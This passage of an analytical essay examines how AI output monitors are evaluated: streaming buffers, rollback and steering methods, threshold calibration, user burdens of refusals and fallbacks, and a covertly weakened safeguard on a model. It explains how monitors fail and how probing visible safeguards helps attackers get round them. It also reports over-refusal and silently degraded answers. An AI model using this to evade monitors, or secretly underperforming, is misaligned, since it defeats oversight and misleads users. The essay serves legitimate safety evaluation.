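Drafts that pass unchanged contribute nothing, so judges need to compare only the drafts that the monitor changed.

In the painkiller example, suppose judges give the dangerous answer −10, a sound answer 1, and an answer without the dose sentence 0.6. Deleting the sentence raises the score by 10.6 if the dose was dangerous and lowers it by 0.4 if it was sound. Deletion therefore raises the average score if more than about 4% of the flagged drafts are dangerous, so a monitor can be useful even if most of its interventions are mistakes. If the dangerous answer scored −2, the threshold would be about 13%. Judges should therefore rate harm and usefulness separately, so that a developer can change how much each counts without repeating the study.

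Drafts vary randomly, so an evaluator needs several for each request. If a model writes the corrections, the evaluator also needs several corrections of each draft. Five attempts per task were too few for Jain and Vedam's deliberately strict test to settle any of 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing. It also helps to measure chance variation directly. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of messages between agents, does this by rerunning identical prompts alongside the changed ones.

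Judges should see the two answers without knowing which one the monitor changed. This is possible when the monitor rewrites an answer smoothly, but a refusal or a visible tag reveals the change. The order in which judges see the answers also matters, so *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research proposals, has its AI judge assess every pair in both orders. AI judges also need testing before they are used. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model compared answers written to meet a criterion with answers written to violate it, and reversed its verdict as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

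Even a careful comparison of two texts doesn't show what the user does next. A user who receives the redacted answer may ask a follow-up question, look up the dose elsewhere or give up. A developer can't ethically send real patients the dangerous version to see what they would do with it.

#### Studies that cover part of this design

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) had 31 people judge 60 pairs of corrected texts. In each pair, one version came from a general request to make the text respectful, and the other from a request to change only the harmful words. The judges chose the version they preferred and rated how well it kept the original meaning. This design can show which correction people prefer, but not whether either is better than leaving the text alone. The study used only one output per method for each text, so it did not measure how much the corrections vary.

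*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tests a system that corrects a model's reasoning as it writes, and compares the results with the uncorrected text. Over five repeats, accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points among flagged answers and did not measurably change among the rest. The unflagged answers are a useful check, because the corrections could not have caused a difference there.

The closest study to the painkiller example is *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, which followed individual claims from the draft to the final answer. In each run, four versions of the checker received the same draft, so differences in what they initially flagged did not come from the draft. The system's own corrections introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that it flagged in its final answers.

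The study reports real errors in 1.7% of final answers, but this figure excludes errors that the checker accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the system's verdicts found 5 wrong, or about 3% of all accepted claims after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. The researchers also evaluated claims one at a time, so they did not measure whether the whole answer became more useful.

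A correction step can do more harm than good even if it rarely spoils a correct answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes this point about models that revise their own answers, and the same arithmetic applies to a monitor. If 95% of drafts are already correct and the monitor repairs 40% of the others, it gains two correct answers per hundred drafts, but it loses both if it spoils 2.1% of the correct drafts.

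## Stopping or rewinding an answer while it is being written

Comparing a draft with its correction is easiest when both are complete. But most chat services stream their answers, showing each word as soon as the model produces it, so the monitor has to act on an unfinished draft. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), the service can either hold text back until the monitor has checked it, which makes users wait, or show it immediately, which lets some users read harmful words before the monitor acts.

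A monitor can reduce both the wait and the exposure by reacting to the first sign of a problem, but it will then stop more harmless answers.

### What a hidden buffer costs

A buffer is text that the model has written but the service has not yet shown. With a buffer of eight words, the user sees each word eight words late.

In the painkiller example, suppose the model writes ten words a second and the monitor detects the dangerous sentence only at its last word, word 60. The service then ends the answer and removes the sentence, including any part already on the screen.

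| Buffer | Added wait for the first word | Words shown and then retracted | What the reader saw of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 12 | All of it |
| 4 words | 0.4 s | 8 | "Adults may take twelve tablets at once if" |
| 8 words | 0.8 s | 4 | "Adults may take twelve" |
| 12 words | 1.2 s | 0 | Nothing |

In every row, the reader also loses the 60 words of sound advice after the stop. The edit distance is 72 in every row, because it doesn't depend on whether the reader saw the deleted sentence.

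A 12-word buffer is enough here, but some alarms take longer. Suppose that, of every 100 alarms, 50 come within 8 words of the start of the offending passage, 30 more within 16, another 15 within 32, and the last 5 later. An 8-word buffer then leaves 50 visible retractions, a 16-word buffer leaves 20, and a 32-word buffer leaves 5.

The buffer makes every user wait, including those whose answers are harmless. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the monitor intervened in 189. Lengthening the buffer from 8 to 16 words would avoid about 57 visible retractions and add roughly 140 seconds of waiting, summed across all users, for each one avoided. Going from 16 to 32 words would add about 560 seconds for each further retraction avoided.

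Holding back text for checking can delay the first word much more than the last, because the service can release the whole buffer after the final check. Evaluators should therefore report the two delays separately. *SentGuard* holds back one chunk of about ten tokens and checks it while the model writes the next. In a simulation with 160-token answers, this added 36 milliseconds in total at most of the writing speeds tested, compared with 576 if the model paused for every check. But at the slowest speed, 20 tokens a second, the first chunk takes half a second to write before it can be checked and shown. A single check at the end would also add only 36 milliseconds to the total, but if the service held back the whole answer until then, the user would see nothing for eight seconds at that speed.

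At the other extreme, *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before releasing it. This keeps the buffer very short, but it prevents exposure only if the monitor can recognise harm as it begins. For example, a monitor can't tell from the word "Adults" that a dangerous dose will follow.

### Judging unfinished answers

The simplest streaming monitor is a classifier trained on complete answers that runs again after every new token. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* with a version of the language model Qwen2.5. On complete answers, the classifier passed 93% of the harmless ones. On growing fragments it passed only 63%, so it would have cut off more than a third of the harmless answers. It still caught 98% of the harmful ones.

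One reason is that the classifier treats each fragment as a finished answer. A harmless answer may begin by repeating a hateful claim and reject it only in the next sentence. Frequent checks also create more opportunities for a false alarm. *SentGuard* reports a similar problem with WildGuard, a classifier for complete answers. It did very well on the complete answers in one benchmark, but when it checked them sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. SentGuard, which was also trained on partial answers, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe answers across five benchmarks.

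#### Training on word-level labels

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor to judge fragments directly. To train it, they created FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for every word. They produced the labels in three steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless.
2. The researchers discard answers whose sentence labels contradict the label for the whole answer.
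3. In each harmful sentence, they label content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, and leave out function words such as "of" and "the".

The labels are crude. In the painkiller answer, this rule would label "tablets" and "pain" as harmful. But a monitor trained on these labels did better than monitors trained on three alternatives, including one where every word of a harmful answer was labelled harmful.

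During training, one part of the monitor scores each token and another classifies the whole answer. The training penalises the monitor for classifying an answer as harmful without giving any token a high score. This encourages the token scores to reflect whether the answer will turn out to be harmful. Li and colleagues then remove the part that classifies whole answers, because a live monitor runs while the answer is still incomplete.

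If c_j is the harm score of token j and θ is the threshold for a harmful token, the monitor stops the answer at the first token i for which

Σ [c_j ≥ θ] ≥ k

where the left side counts the tokens up to i whose scores reach the threshold. The main tests used k = 4. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. The count never resets, so a long harmless answer has more chances to reach k than a short one.

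#### Accuracy and timing

On FineHarm's test set, the largest version passed 97.7% of harmless answers and caught 97.2% of harmful ones. On average, it read 18% of a harmful answer before stopping it, but it has to read harmless answers to the end.

A low share read is not necessarily good, since a monitor that stopped every answer at the first word would have the lowest share possible. A better test compares where the monitor stops with where the harm begins. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, asked people to mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers. The Streaming Content Monitor and another leading streaming monitor tended to stop before that token. Fang and colleagues, who propose a rival system, take this as a sign that these monitors react to keywords. An early stop can still spare the reader harmful text if the answer was about to become harmful.

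Stopping an answer partway can cut off a separate task. One FineHarm prompt asks the model to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to hack into someone's email and suggest a healthy breakfast. If a monitor stops the answer at the third task, the user doesn't get the breakfast suggestion either.

The high accuracy did not carry over to other datasets. On ToxicChat, the largest version caught only 43% of harmful texts, and fewer than half of its alarms were correct. On ToxiGen, it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts. *FreoStream* (2026) also lists blocking sensitive but harmless content as a common fault of streaming monitors. A developer should therefore measure false alarms on the service's own traffic.

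Speed was less of a problem. The monitor can check one token while the model writes the next, so each token takes as long as the slower of the two steps. In tests with a monitor and a model of the same size, checking took 1.22 milliseconds per token and writing took 1.25. The monitor could therefore keep up while running one token behind.

### Going back a few words

A buffer also lets the service replace text before anyone has read it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, use this to correct an answer and continue it. Their system works as follows:

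1. It hides the most recent b tokens from the user.
2. Each time the model has written another b/2 tokens, a guard model checks everything written so far, including the hidden part.
3. If the guard model finds the text unsafe, the system deletes the b hidden tokens and returns the model to its state before it wrote them.
4. It asks the model to criticise its own answer briefly, beginning with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
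5. The criticism goes into the empty buffer, and the model continues from there.
6. The guard model checks the new text, and the system repeats the process if necessary, up to a set number of attempts.

Hu and colleagues describe this as invisible to the user. The user doesn't see the deleted text, but the apology becomes part of the answer.

Average Wait Tokens measures disruption by giving each answer a score of b, the buffer size in tokens, for the initial wait and another b each time the system refills the buffer after a rollback. Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the result independent of the hardware, but the average hides large differences between users. With a buffer of 40 tokens, the self-criticism method averaged 57, or about 0.43 refills per answer, so more than half of the answers had no refills and their users waited only for the initial 40 tokens. An answer with five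 refills would score 240. The measure also doesn't distinguish waits caused by false alarms from waits caused by necessary corrections.

| What happens after an alarm | Harmful answers | Quality score | Average Wait Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply tries again | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66 |
| The model tries again with its word choices steered away from those of an unsafe model | 4.6% | 49.6 | 58 |
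| The model criticises itself, then continues | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57 |

The quality score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged an answer better than its own. Simply trying again caused the longest waits, probably because the new text was often unsafe too and triggered another rollback.

The rollback system also limits how much of the output the correction affects. When Hu and colleagues applied the steering in the second row to every token of every answer, 6.6% of answers were still harmful and the quality score fell almost to zero. Restricting the steering to flagged passages produced fewer harmful answers and a higher quality score.

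Lengthening the buffer used waiting time better than adding attempts. With longer buffers, the share of harmful answers fell to about 1% at an average wait of around 120 tokens. With a 20-token buffer and more attempts, the share levelled off near 4.5%. A longer buffer lets the system go back further, perhaps to before the answer started to go wrong, whereas repeated attempts with a short buffer all start from the same place. Quality gradually declined under both approaches.

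These harm rates are probably too low, because the same guard model triggered the corrections and evaluated the final answers. Any harm it missed during writing could also be missing from the results. The system is not formally sound either, because it lets the answer continue if every attempt at correction fails, although a developer could make it refuse instead.

### Steering without going back

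*SAFENUDGE* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) leaves the existing text in place and changes what follows. When a classifier raises an alarm, the system replaces the latest token with a message that begins "Sorry, I was about to generate an unsafe response". It then repeats the last few tokens before the alarm so that the sentence continues smoothly. Both the message and the repeated tokens are hidden from the user.

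This method needs no buffer and retracts nothing, but whatever the user has already read stays on the screen. In one example, an answer that opened by promising a tutorial on stealing credit card details became a general explanation of how such thefts happen, but the promise remained visible.

Fonseca and colleagues tested SafeNudge on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and forced the model's answers to harmful requests to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a". They compared two sources of alarms, a small classifier and WildGuard, and also had the model review its own finished answers.

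| Method | Unsafe answers | Perplexity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 78.8% | 5.4 | 0.226 |
| SafeNudge with a small classifier | 45.0% | 6.6 | 0.295 |
| SafeNudge with WildGuard | 41.5% | 6.1 | 0.243 |
| Review of the finished answer | 21.5% | 17.2 | 4.608 |

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and a low value usually indicates fluent writing. SafeNudge raised perplexity only slightly. But perplexity doesn't measure whether an answer is useful or correct. For example, "take twelve tablets" can be just as fluent as "take two tablets".

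The time per token exaggerates how slow the final review was, because Fonseca and colleagues divide the total time by the number of tokens in the final answer. If the model writes a long answer and then replaces it with a one-line refusal, the total time is divided by only a few tokens. Comparing total waits would be fairer.

The results for WildGuard have the opposite problem, because they come from harmful requests. On ordinary tasks, SafeNudge took 0.929 seconds per token with WildGuard, compared with 0.306 with the small classifier. Harmful requests probably show less delay because the system allows only one nudge per answer, so it can stop checking once it has intervened, but it must check a harmless answer to the end. Delay should therefore be measured on harmless requests, which make up most traffic. *PGuard* (2026) describes a two-stage arrangement that uses less computation, like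 that of Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers, in which the slower model reads only flagged content.

SafeNudge also lowered the score on a test of following ordinary instructions from 60.8% to about 55%. WildGuard's small advantage in the table may come from its being both monitor and judge. When Llama Guard judged the same answers, the small classifier did slightly better, with 25.0% of answers unsafe compared with 27.3% for WildGuard.

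The method depends on the model responding to the hidden message. With a version of Llama trained not to refuse, WildGuard still classified 93.5% of answers as unsafe, down from 98.5%. CARE's self-criticism probably has a similar weakness, but no common test compares the two systems.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

All these monitors need a threshold for raising an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, an ICML workshop paper, choose it by risk control, a statistical method that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit. Let s_t be the monitor's safety score after step t, with low scores indicating danger. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where

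s_t < λ

The developer collects safe answers from the service, runs the monitor on them, and counts how many would trigger an alarm at each possible value of λ. If n is the number of safe answers, m the number that trigger an alarm and ε the highest acceptable false alarm rate, the developer picks the largest λ for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 199 safe answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold λ may cause at most nine false alarms. A safe answer counts as a false alarm if its score falls below λ at any step. The limit therefore applies to whole answers rather than individual checks, which addresses the problem that frequent checks create more false alarms.

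The false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most ε on average over the sets of answers the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold with a higher rate. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but gives a more cautious threshold and typically needs more data. Even the basic version needs many examples when the limit is low. At 0.1%, the developer needs at least 999 safe answers, none of which may trigger an alarm.

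Both versions assume that the collected answers are representative of those the monitor will check later, and that people have labelled them correctly. A new model or a change in what users ask can make the first assumption false. Because the limit applies to the overall rate of false alarms, the rate on one subject, such as medicines, can also be much higher.

#### Results

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on solutions to maths problems, where "unsafe" meant incorrect, and on two sets of harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. The method caught nearly all harmful answers on FineHarm, where it used a monitor from Li and colleagues that had been trained on similar answers. It caught fewer than 80% of harmful answers in conversations where people had tried to provoke them, using Llama Guard as the monitor. Risk control limits false alarms, but it cannot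 help a weak monitor detect more harm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly cites evidence that a monitor can rank cases well and still give few useful early warnings when false alarms must be rare.

On the maths problems, the method flagged incorrect solutions about halfway through on average. A more complex statistical method caught more of them, but later. This measure of delay includes only the errors a monitor catches, so a monitor that misses late or difficult errors can look faster than one that catches them. A fair comparison would use only the errors both monitors caught.

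A developer can instead limit the share of unsafe answers that the monitor misses, by choosing the smallest λ that meets the limit on a set of unsafe examples. This method does not limit false alarms. In the maths tests, strict limits on missed errors led to many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had solved 90% of the problems.

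## What the user bears, and whether the correction is visible

A limit on false alarms counts every alarm equally, but one may set a user back half a second and another an afternoon's work. The harm depends on what the service does after the alarm and on whether the user knows about it.

### Costs outside the text

In an invented example, a security engineer asks an assistant to explain a suspicious file, and the monitor blocks the answer. The engineer rewords the request twice, gives up, and gets a good explanation from another company's model. A text measure would record three blocked answers, and a measure of finished work might record a success. Neither would include the twenty minutes the engineer lost or the chance that they go straight to the other company next time.

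| Cost to the user | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Waiting | Added seconds on harmless requests, with the slowest 5% reported separately |
| Repeated attempts | Messages and minutes from the first request until the user finishes or gives up |
| Money | Charges for blocked requests and for the substitute model's answers |
| Loss of trust | Share of users who come back after an intervention, compared with similar users who had none |
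| Not knowing why an answer is poor | Share of users who can correctly tell whether a monitor affected their answer |
| Proving identity | Days from application to access, and the share of legitimate applicants who fail or give up |
| Uneven burden | All of these costs by occupation, and the share of interventions that fall on the most affected 1% of users |

Risky-looking requests can delay a user's other requests too. After many of them, OpenAI runs account-level checks. These have no fixed length, since new risky activity extends them, and activity in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can affect the same person's chats in ChatGPT. An evaluator who timed only the risky requests would miss the delay on the others.

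Retrying also takes effort. After a fallback from Claude Fable 5, the conversation stays with the substitute model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger another fallback. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message, but its classifiers also check files, search results and the assistant's memory, so the user may have to look for a passage that someone else wrote.

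If a classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it when the subject is biology, frontier model development or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), but not when it is cybersecurity. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in the subjects where it charges. Users who have automatic fallback switched on also pay for the substitute model's answer.

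#### Proving who you are

Specialists can sometimes avoid these obstacles by proving their identity, but doing so is also a burden. OpenAI began a pilot for security work in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI's current checklist for individuals in the successor programme, Daybreak, covers subscription plan, identity verification, extra account security and hardware security keys (small devices that confirm a login). For biology, OpenAI accepts applications from eligible researchers at approved organisations, which excludes qualified biologists who work alone.

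Measured by intervention rate, these programmes would look like a pure improvement, because approved users trigger fewer blocks. A fair measure would also count the people who never applied, such as a student without an institution's backing or a researcher who doesn't want to hand over identity documents. Surveys could find some of them, but a company can't use its logs to distinguish a security researcher who gave up from a customer who lost interest.

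#### Who carries the burden

Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions, but the rate was far higher for some kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safety disclosures, reports that 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. In this benchmark, an agent carries out programming tasks at the command line. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Taken at face value, these scores mean the safeguards removed about 70% of the model's advantage over Opus, although differences of a few points can be partly due to chance.

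Biologists were affected more because Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This mainly helped people with everyday health questions, students, and healthcare professionals. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back, and Anthropic still described Fable as unusable for professional biology research. A virologist could therefore have seen little change despite the large average drop. Reporting the fallback rate by occupation would reveal this difference, but the service would need to know users' occupations, which it may have good privacy reasons not to record.

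### How people react to refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study of how people react to different kinds of refusal. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person used four chatbots and rated eight answers, giving 3,840 ratings.

The participants played roles. Before each answer, they read a neutral request and a motive to adopt. A request for classic jokes, for example, came with either a harmless motive (compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book) or a malicious one (finding jokes to rework so that they would offend certain groups). They then saw one of five kinds of answer, which GPT-4o had written in advance:

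- **Direct refusal:** the assistant declines briefly and gives no reason.
- **Refusal with explanation:** it declines and gives the reason.
- **Redirection:** it declines but offers related, safer information.
- **Partial compliance:** it gives general information without details the user could act on, and doesn't mention that it has left anything out.
- **Full compliance:** it answers the request completely.

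Each participant saw one full answer and one refusal from each chatbot, and saw each kind of refusal once, so each kind received 480 ratings. Some participants received refusals only when their motives were malicious, as they would with a perfect monitor, and others only when their motives were harmless. Participants rated each answer immediately on seven-point scales for measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency, frustration and willingness to use the assistant again.

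All four kinds of refusal in this study scored worse than a full answer. Direct refusal did worst. Partial compliance, which gives a vague answer, did best, losing less than half as much as direct refusal on every positive quality. Explaining the refusal and redirection came in between, with explanation slightly ahead, particularly on transparency.

The ratings depended most on whether the answer matched what the participant expected, and the assigned motive had almost no effect by itself. Participants in malicious roles also reacted more negatively to refusals than those in harmless roles, even though refusing the malicious roles was correct. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an intervention was justified, and a monitor designed only to maximise it would never intervene.

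#### The best-liked refusal is a hidden one

Partial compliance is vague throughout, whereas a partial repair can leave the rest of an answer as precise as before. Zheng and colleagues say partial compliance creates an illusion of compliance, so people were least likely to recognise a refusal when it was the kind they liked best.

This affects how we should read the ratings, because participants gave them before they could discover that an answer was useless in practice. Someone who asks how to remove malicious software from a laptop may be satisfied with a few general paragraphs until they try to follow them. Participants even rated partial compliance as more transparent than an open refusal, although only the refusal made clear that the assistant was withholding something. The transparency scale evidently measured how open an answer seemed.

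A follow-up study could measure the unmeasured part of the burden on users. Participants would rate an answer and then try to use it for a task, while the researchers recorded how long they took and whether they succeeded. The researchers would then reveal which answers had left something out and ask for new ratings. The drop in ratings would show how much discovering a hidden correction reduces people's goodwill.

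The study is also limited because participants had no real need for the answers and couldn't ask a follow-up question, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't observe repeated attempts or people giving up. They also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their roles. The ranking of the four refusals is good evidence about first impressions among American online participants, but it doesn't establish which refusal serves people best over a week of work.

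### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several new safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned these safeguards cautiously to release the model sooner.

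Another safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models. Fable would answer these requests itself, less effectively, instead of handing them to another model, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Willison (2026), a blog post published the next day, preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

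Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers. It could modify the prompt before passing it to the model. It could use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights to change the model's behaviour. In each case the user would receive an answer under Fable's name, with no sign that Fable could have written a better one.

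The restriction targeted work such as building pipelines for training large models, connecting many chips for a training run, and designing AI chips. Anthropic said its main concern was that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a heavy burden on a few customers. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of all customers, sent an average amount of traffic each and received all of the weakened answers, about 30% of their requests would be affected. If they sent ten times the average, which is plausible for companies that train AI models, about 3% would be affected.

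#### The backlash

Researchers and developers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports criticism from open-source researchers who already opposed Anthropic's policies and from AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. Only some of their objections concerned secrecy.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage" and argued that it supported the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. On this argument, a correction that affects 0.03% of traffic can reduce trust in a company among people whose answers it never changed.

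Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would continue to use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. A visible notice does not answer this objection. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about people who build AI tools for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Anthropic replied that the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding and AI work.

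#### The reversal

Anthropic changed course the day after the launch. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and developers using the model's programming interface (API) would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised.

In a follow-up post, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic on why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

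If a notice appears whenever the classifier flags a request, someone trying to get around the safeguard can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. The developer then has to broaden the classifier to catch the rewordings, which makes it flag more harmless requests too. Without a notice, the person learns much less from each attempt, so a narrower classifier may be enough. Anthropic didn't publish a false positive rate for either version, though, so outsiders can't tell how large this advantage was.

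The restriction itself remained. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also justified it on national security grounds, since foreign adversaries might use Claude to optimise their own chips. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to describe the visible version. The next day, it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US export control directive, so the visible version was in use for at most a few days before the interruption.

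The revised system card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Anthropic tracked these failures because they led to apparent distress in the model, and it found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. But the prototypes illustrate how a user of a secretly weakened model might face an assistant that keeps making mistakes for no apparent reason.

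### How OpenAI handles rerouting

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in September 2025, when ChatGPT began sending emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more conservative model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes anger among paying users who wanted to keep the model they had chosen, such as GPT-4o, and accused the company of secretly switching models.

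The substitute model may well have given safer answers in some of these conversations. But a user who chose a model for its manner, and perhaps talked with it for months, can notice a loss even when the new answer is just as accurate. Neither edit distance nor task scores would measure this loss. An evaluator could instead measure how often users get answers from a model they didn't select, and ask them how much the difference bothered them.

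OpenAI also rerouted suspected cybersecurity requests after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that legitimate security work could trigger them. The name of the responding model appeared in API request logs. Inside the product, only the newest test version of the command-line program displayed a notice at first, so the rerouting was practically hidden from users of other versions. OpenAI promised to add notices elsewhere within days.

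People who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to switch from checking whole accounts to checking individual requests in most cases, which would stop one suspicious task from affecting the person's other work.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's current documentation instead describes the additional checks, which display a notice while they run. OpenAI offers a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for retries and promises that the checks will not switch models silently. The checks began in Codex and the API, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* now includes ChatGPT as well.

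The wording of the notices has changed too. Some older versions referred to "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" in the user's conversations, which users could easily read as an accusation. The newer notice mentions only the check and the delay, and OpenAI says on its help page that a notice doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. Researchers could compare the two wordings using the scales Zheng and colleagues used.

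| Safeguard | What the user learns at the time | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, cybersecurity and biology | Which model answered | Edit and retry, turn off automatic switching, send feedback |
| Fable 5, frontier model development, first version | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Fable 5, frontier model development, revised | Which model answered, or the reason for a refusal in the API | Edit and retry, turn off automatic switching, send feedback |
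| GPT-5.3-Codex, suspected cyberattacks | Which model answered, though not in every product at first | Report a mistake, verify identity |
| GPT-5.6, extra checks | That a check is running, and whether OpenAI withholds the answer | Wait, retry with a weaker model, narrow the request, contact support |

When automatic switching is off, a flagged Fable request pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to rewrite the request or send it to a weaker model. This adds a step, but it lets people choose to have no answer rather than one from a model they didn't select.

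### Fewer people affected, or people who can respond

Anthropic's original argument deserves a fair comparison, because a hidden safeguard that wrongly affects very few people could be less of a burden than a visible one that affects many. Let n be the number of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly affects and c the average cost of each to the user. The hidden version is better for users only if

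n(hidden) · c(hidden) < n(visible) · c(visible)

Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly affects ten requests for every one that a hidden safeguard wrongly affects. If users lose five minutes each time they see the visible safeguard's notice and send the question to another model, the ten mistakes take 50 minutes in total. The single hidden mistake might lead an engineer to spend 180 minutes looking for a fault in sound code. The hidden safeguard would be better only if its mistakes took less than 50 minutes each. These numbers are invented, but users will often lose more time per mistake when they don't know that they need to look elsewhere.

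#### Suspicion

A hidden safeguard also makes ordinary failures harder to interpret. Suppose 5% of Fable's normal answers are poor and every deliberately weakened answer is poor. If 0.03% of answers are weakened, a poor answer has only about a 0.6% chance of being one of them, so an average user who blames the safeguard will almost always be wrong. At an organisation where 30% of answers are weakened, a poor answer has about a 90% chance of being a weakened one.

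Users who don't know which of these situations they are in can't tell whether to reword the request, look for a mistake in their own work or switch to another model. Anthropic had described the policy publicly, so anyone who had read the system card knew that some answers would be weaker, but not which ones. A general disclosure is much less useful than a notice attached to a particular answer for someone deciding whether to rely on that answer.

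#### Who could find out anyway

Some users can detect a hidden correction more easily than others. A company that trains frontier models can give Fable problems with known solutions and compare its results with those of other models, but a student who asks a single question about training infrastructure has nothing to compare the answer with. Concealment may therefore work best against people with few resources, while well-funded developers, whom Anthropic was most concerned about, could eventually detect the pattern. It would still slow them down, because they would need many tests to measure a drop in quality but could read a notice immediately.

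Users can't contest a correction they can't detect. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses these reports to narrow its safeguards. A user who receives a weakened answer without knowing it has no reason to file such a report, and might instead complain that the model is bad at the subject. The resulting low number of reports is not evidence that false positives are rare.

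#### What visibility costs

Visible safeguards give attackers information, as Anthropic argued. Leaving the reason out of the notice helps only a little, because someone rewording a request mainly needs to know whether the last version got through. Companies can instead discourage repeated attempts. Anthropic does this by charging for some blocked requests, and OpenAI's account-level checks have a similar effect because they respond to a high volume of risky requests.

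Professionals who study viruses or software vulnerabilities send many requests that look risky, so they face the same charges, delays and lost access that are meant to deter attackers. Most other users benefit from clear notices with almost no burden. An evaluator can measure this difference by comparing these burdens among verified specialists and other users.

A notice is also of limited use if nobody can correct the mistake behind it. A thumbs-down on a GPT-5.6 answer doesn't immediately lift the checks on an account. In the API, if an application doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, suspicious cybersecurity activity by one of them can lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organisation's access temporarily, though the organisation can appeal before the seven-day period ends. When OpenAI has high confidence in a violation, it can block an individual identifier completely, and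 according to its *Safety checks*, it cannot currently unblock one. Measures of how contestable a correction is should therefore include the share of appeals that succeed and how long each takes, as well as whether the user saw a notice.

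## What corrections hide from those who watch the system

Developers and outside overseers, like users, can miss a correction. They judge a model by its outputs, its logs and the alarms it sets off, which together make up the monitoring signal. A monitor that repairs bad drafts improves the outputs but can weaken this signal.

### A worse model behind the same monitor

In this invented example, a company replaces its model with a new version that writes unsafe drafts 2% of the time instead of 1%. The monitor repairs 95% of the unsafe drafts from both versions.

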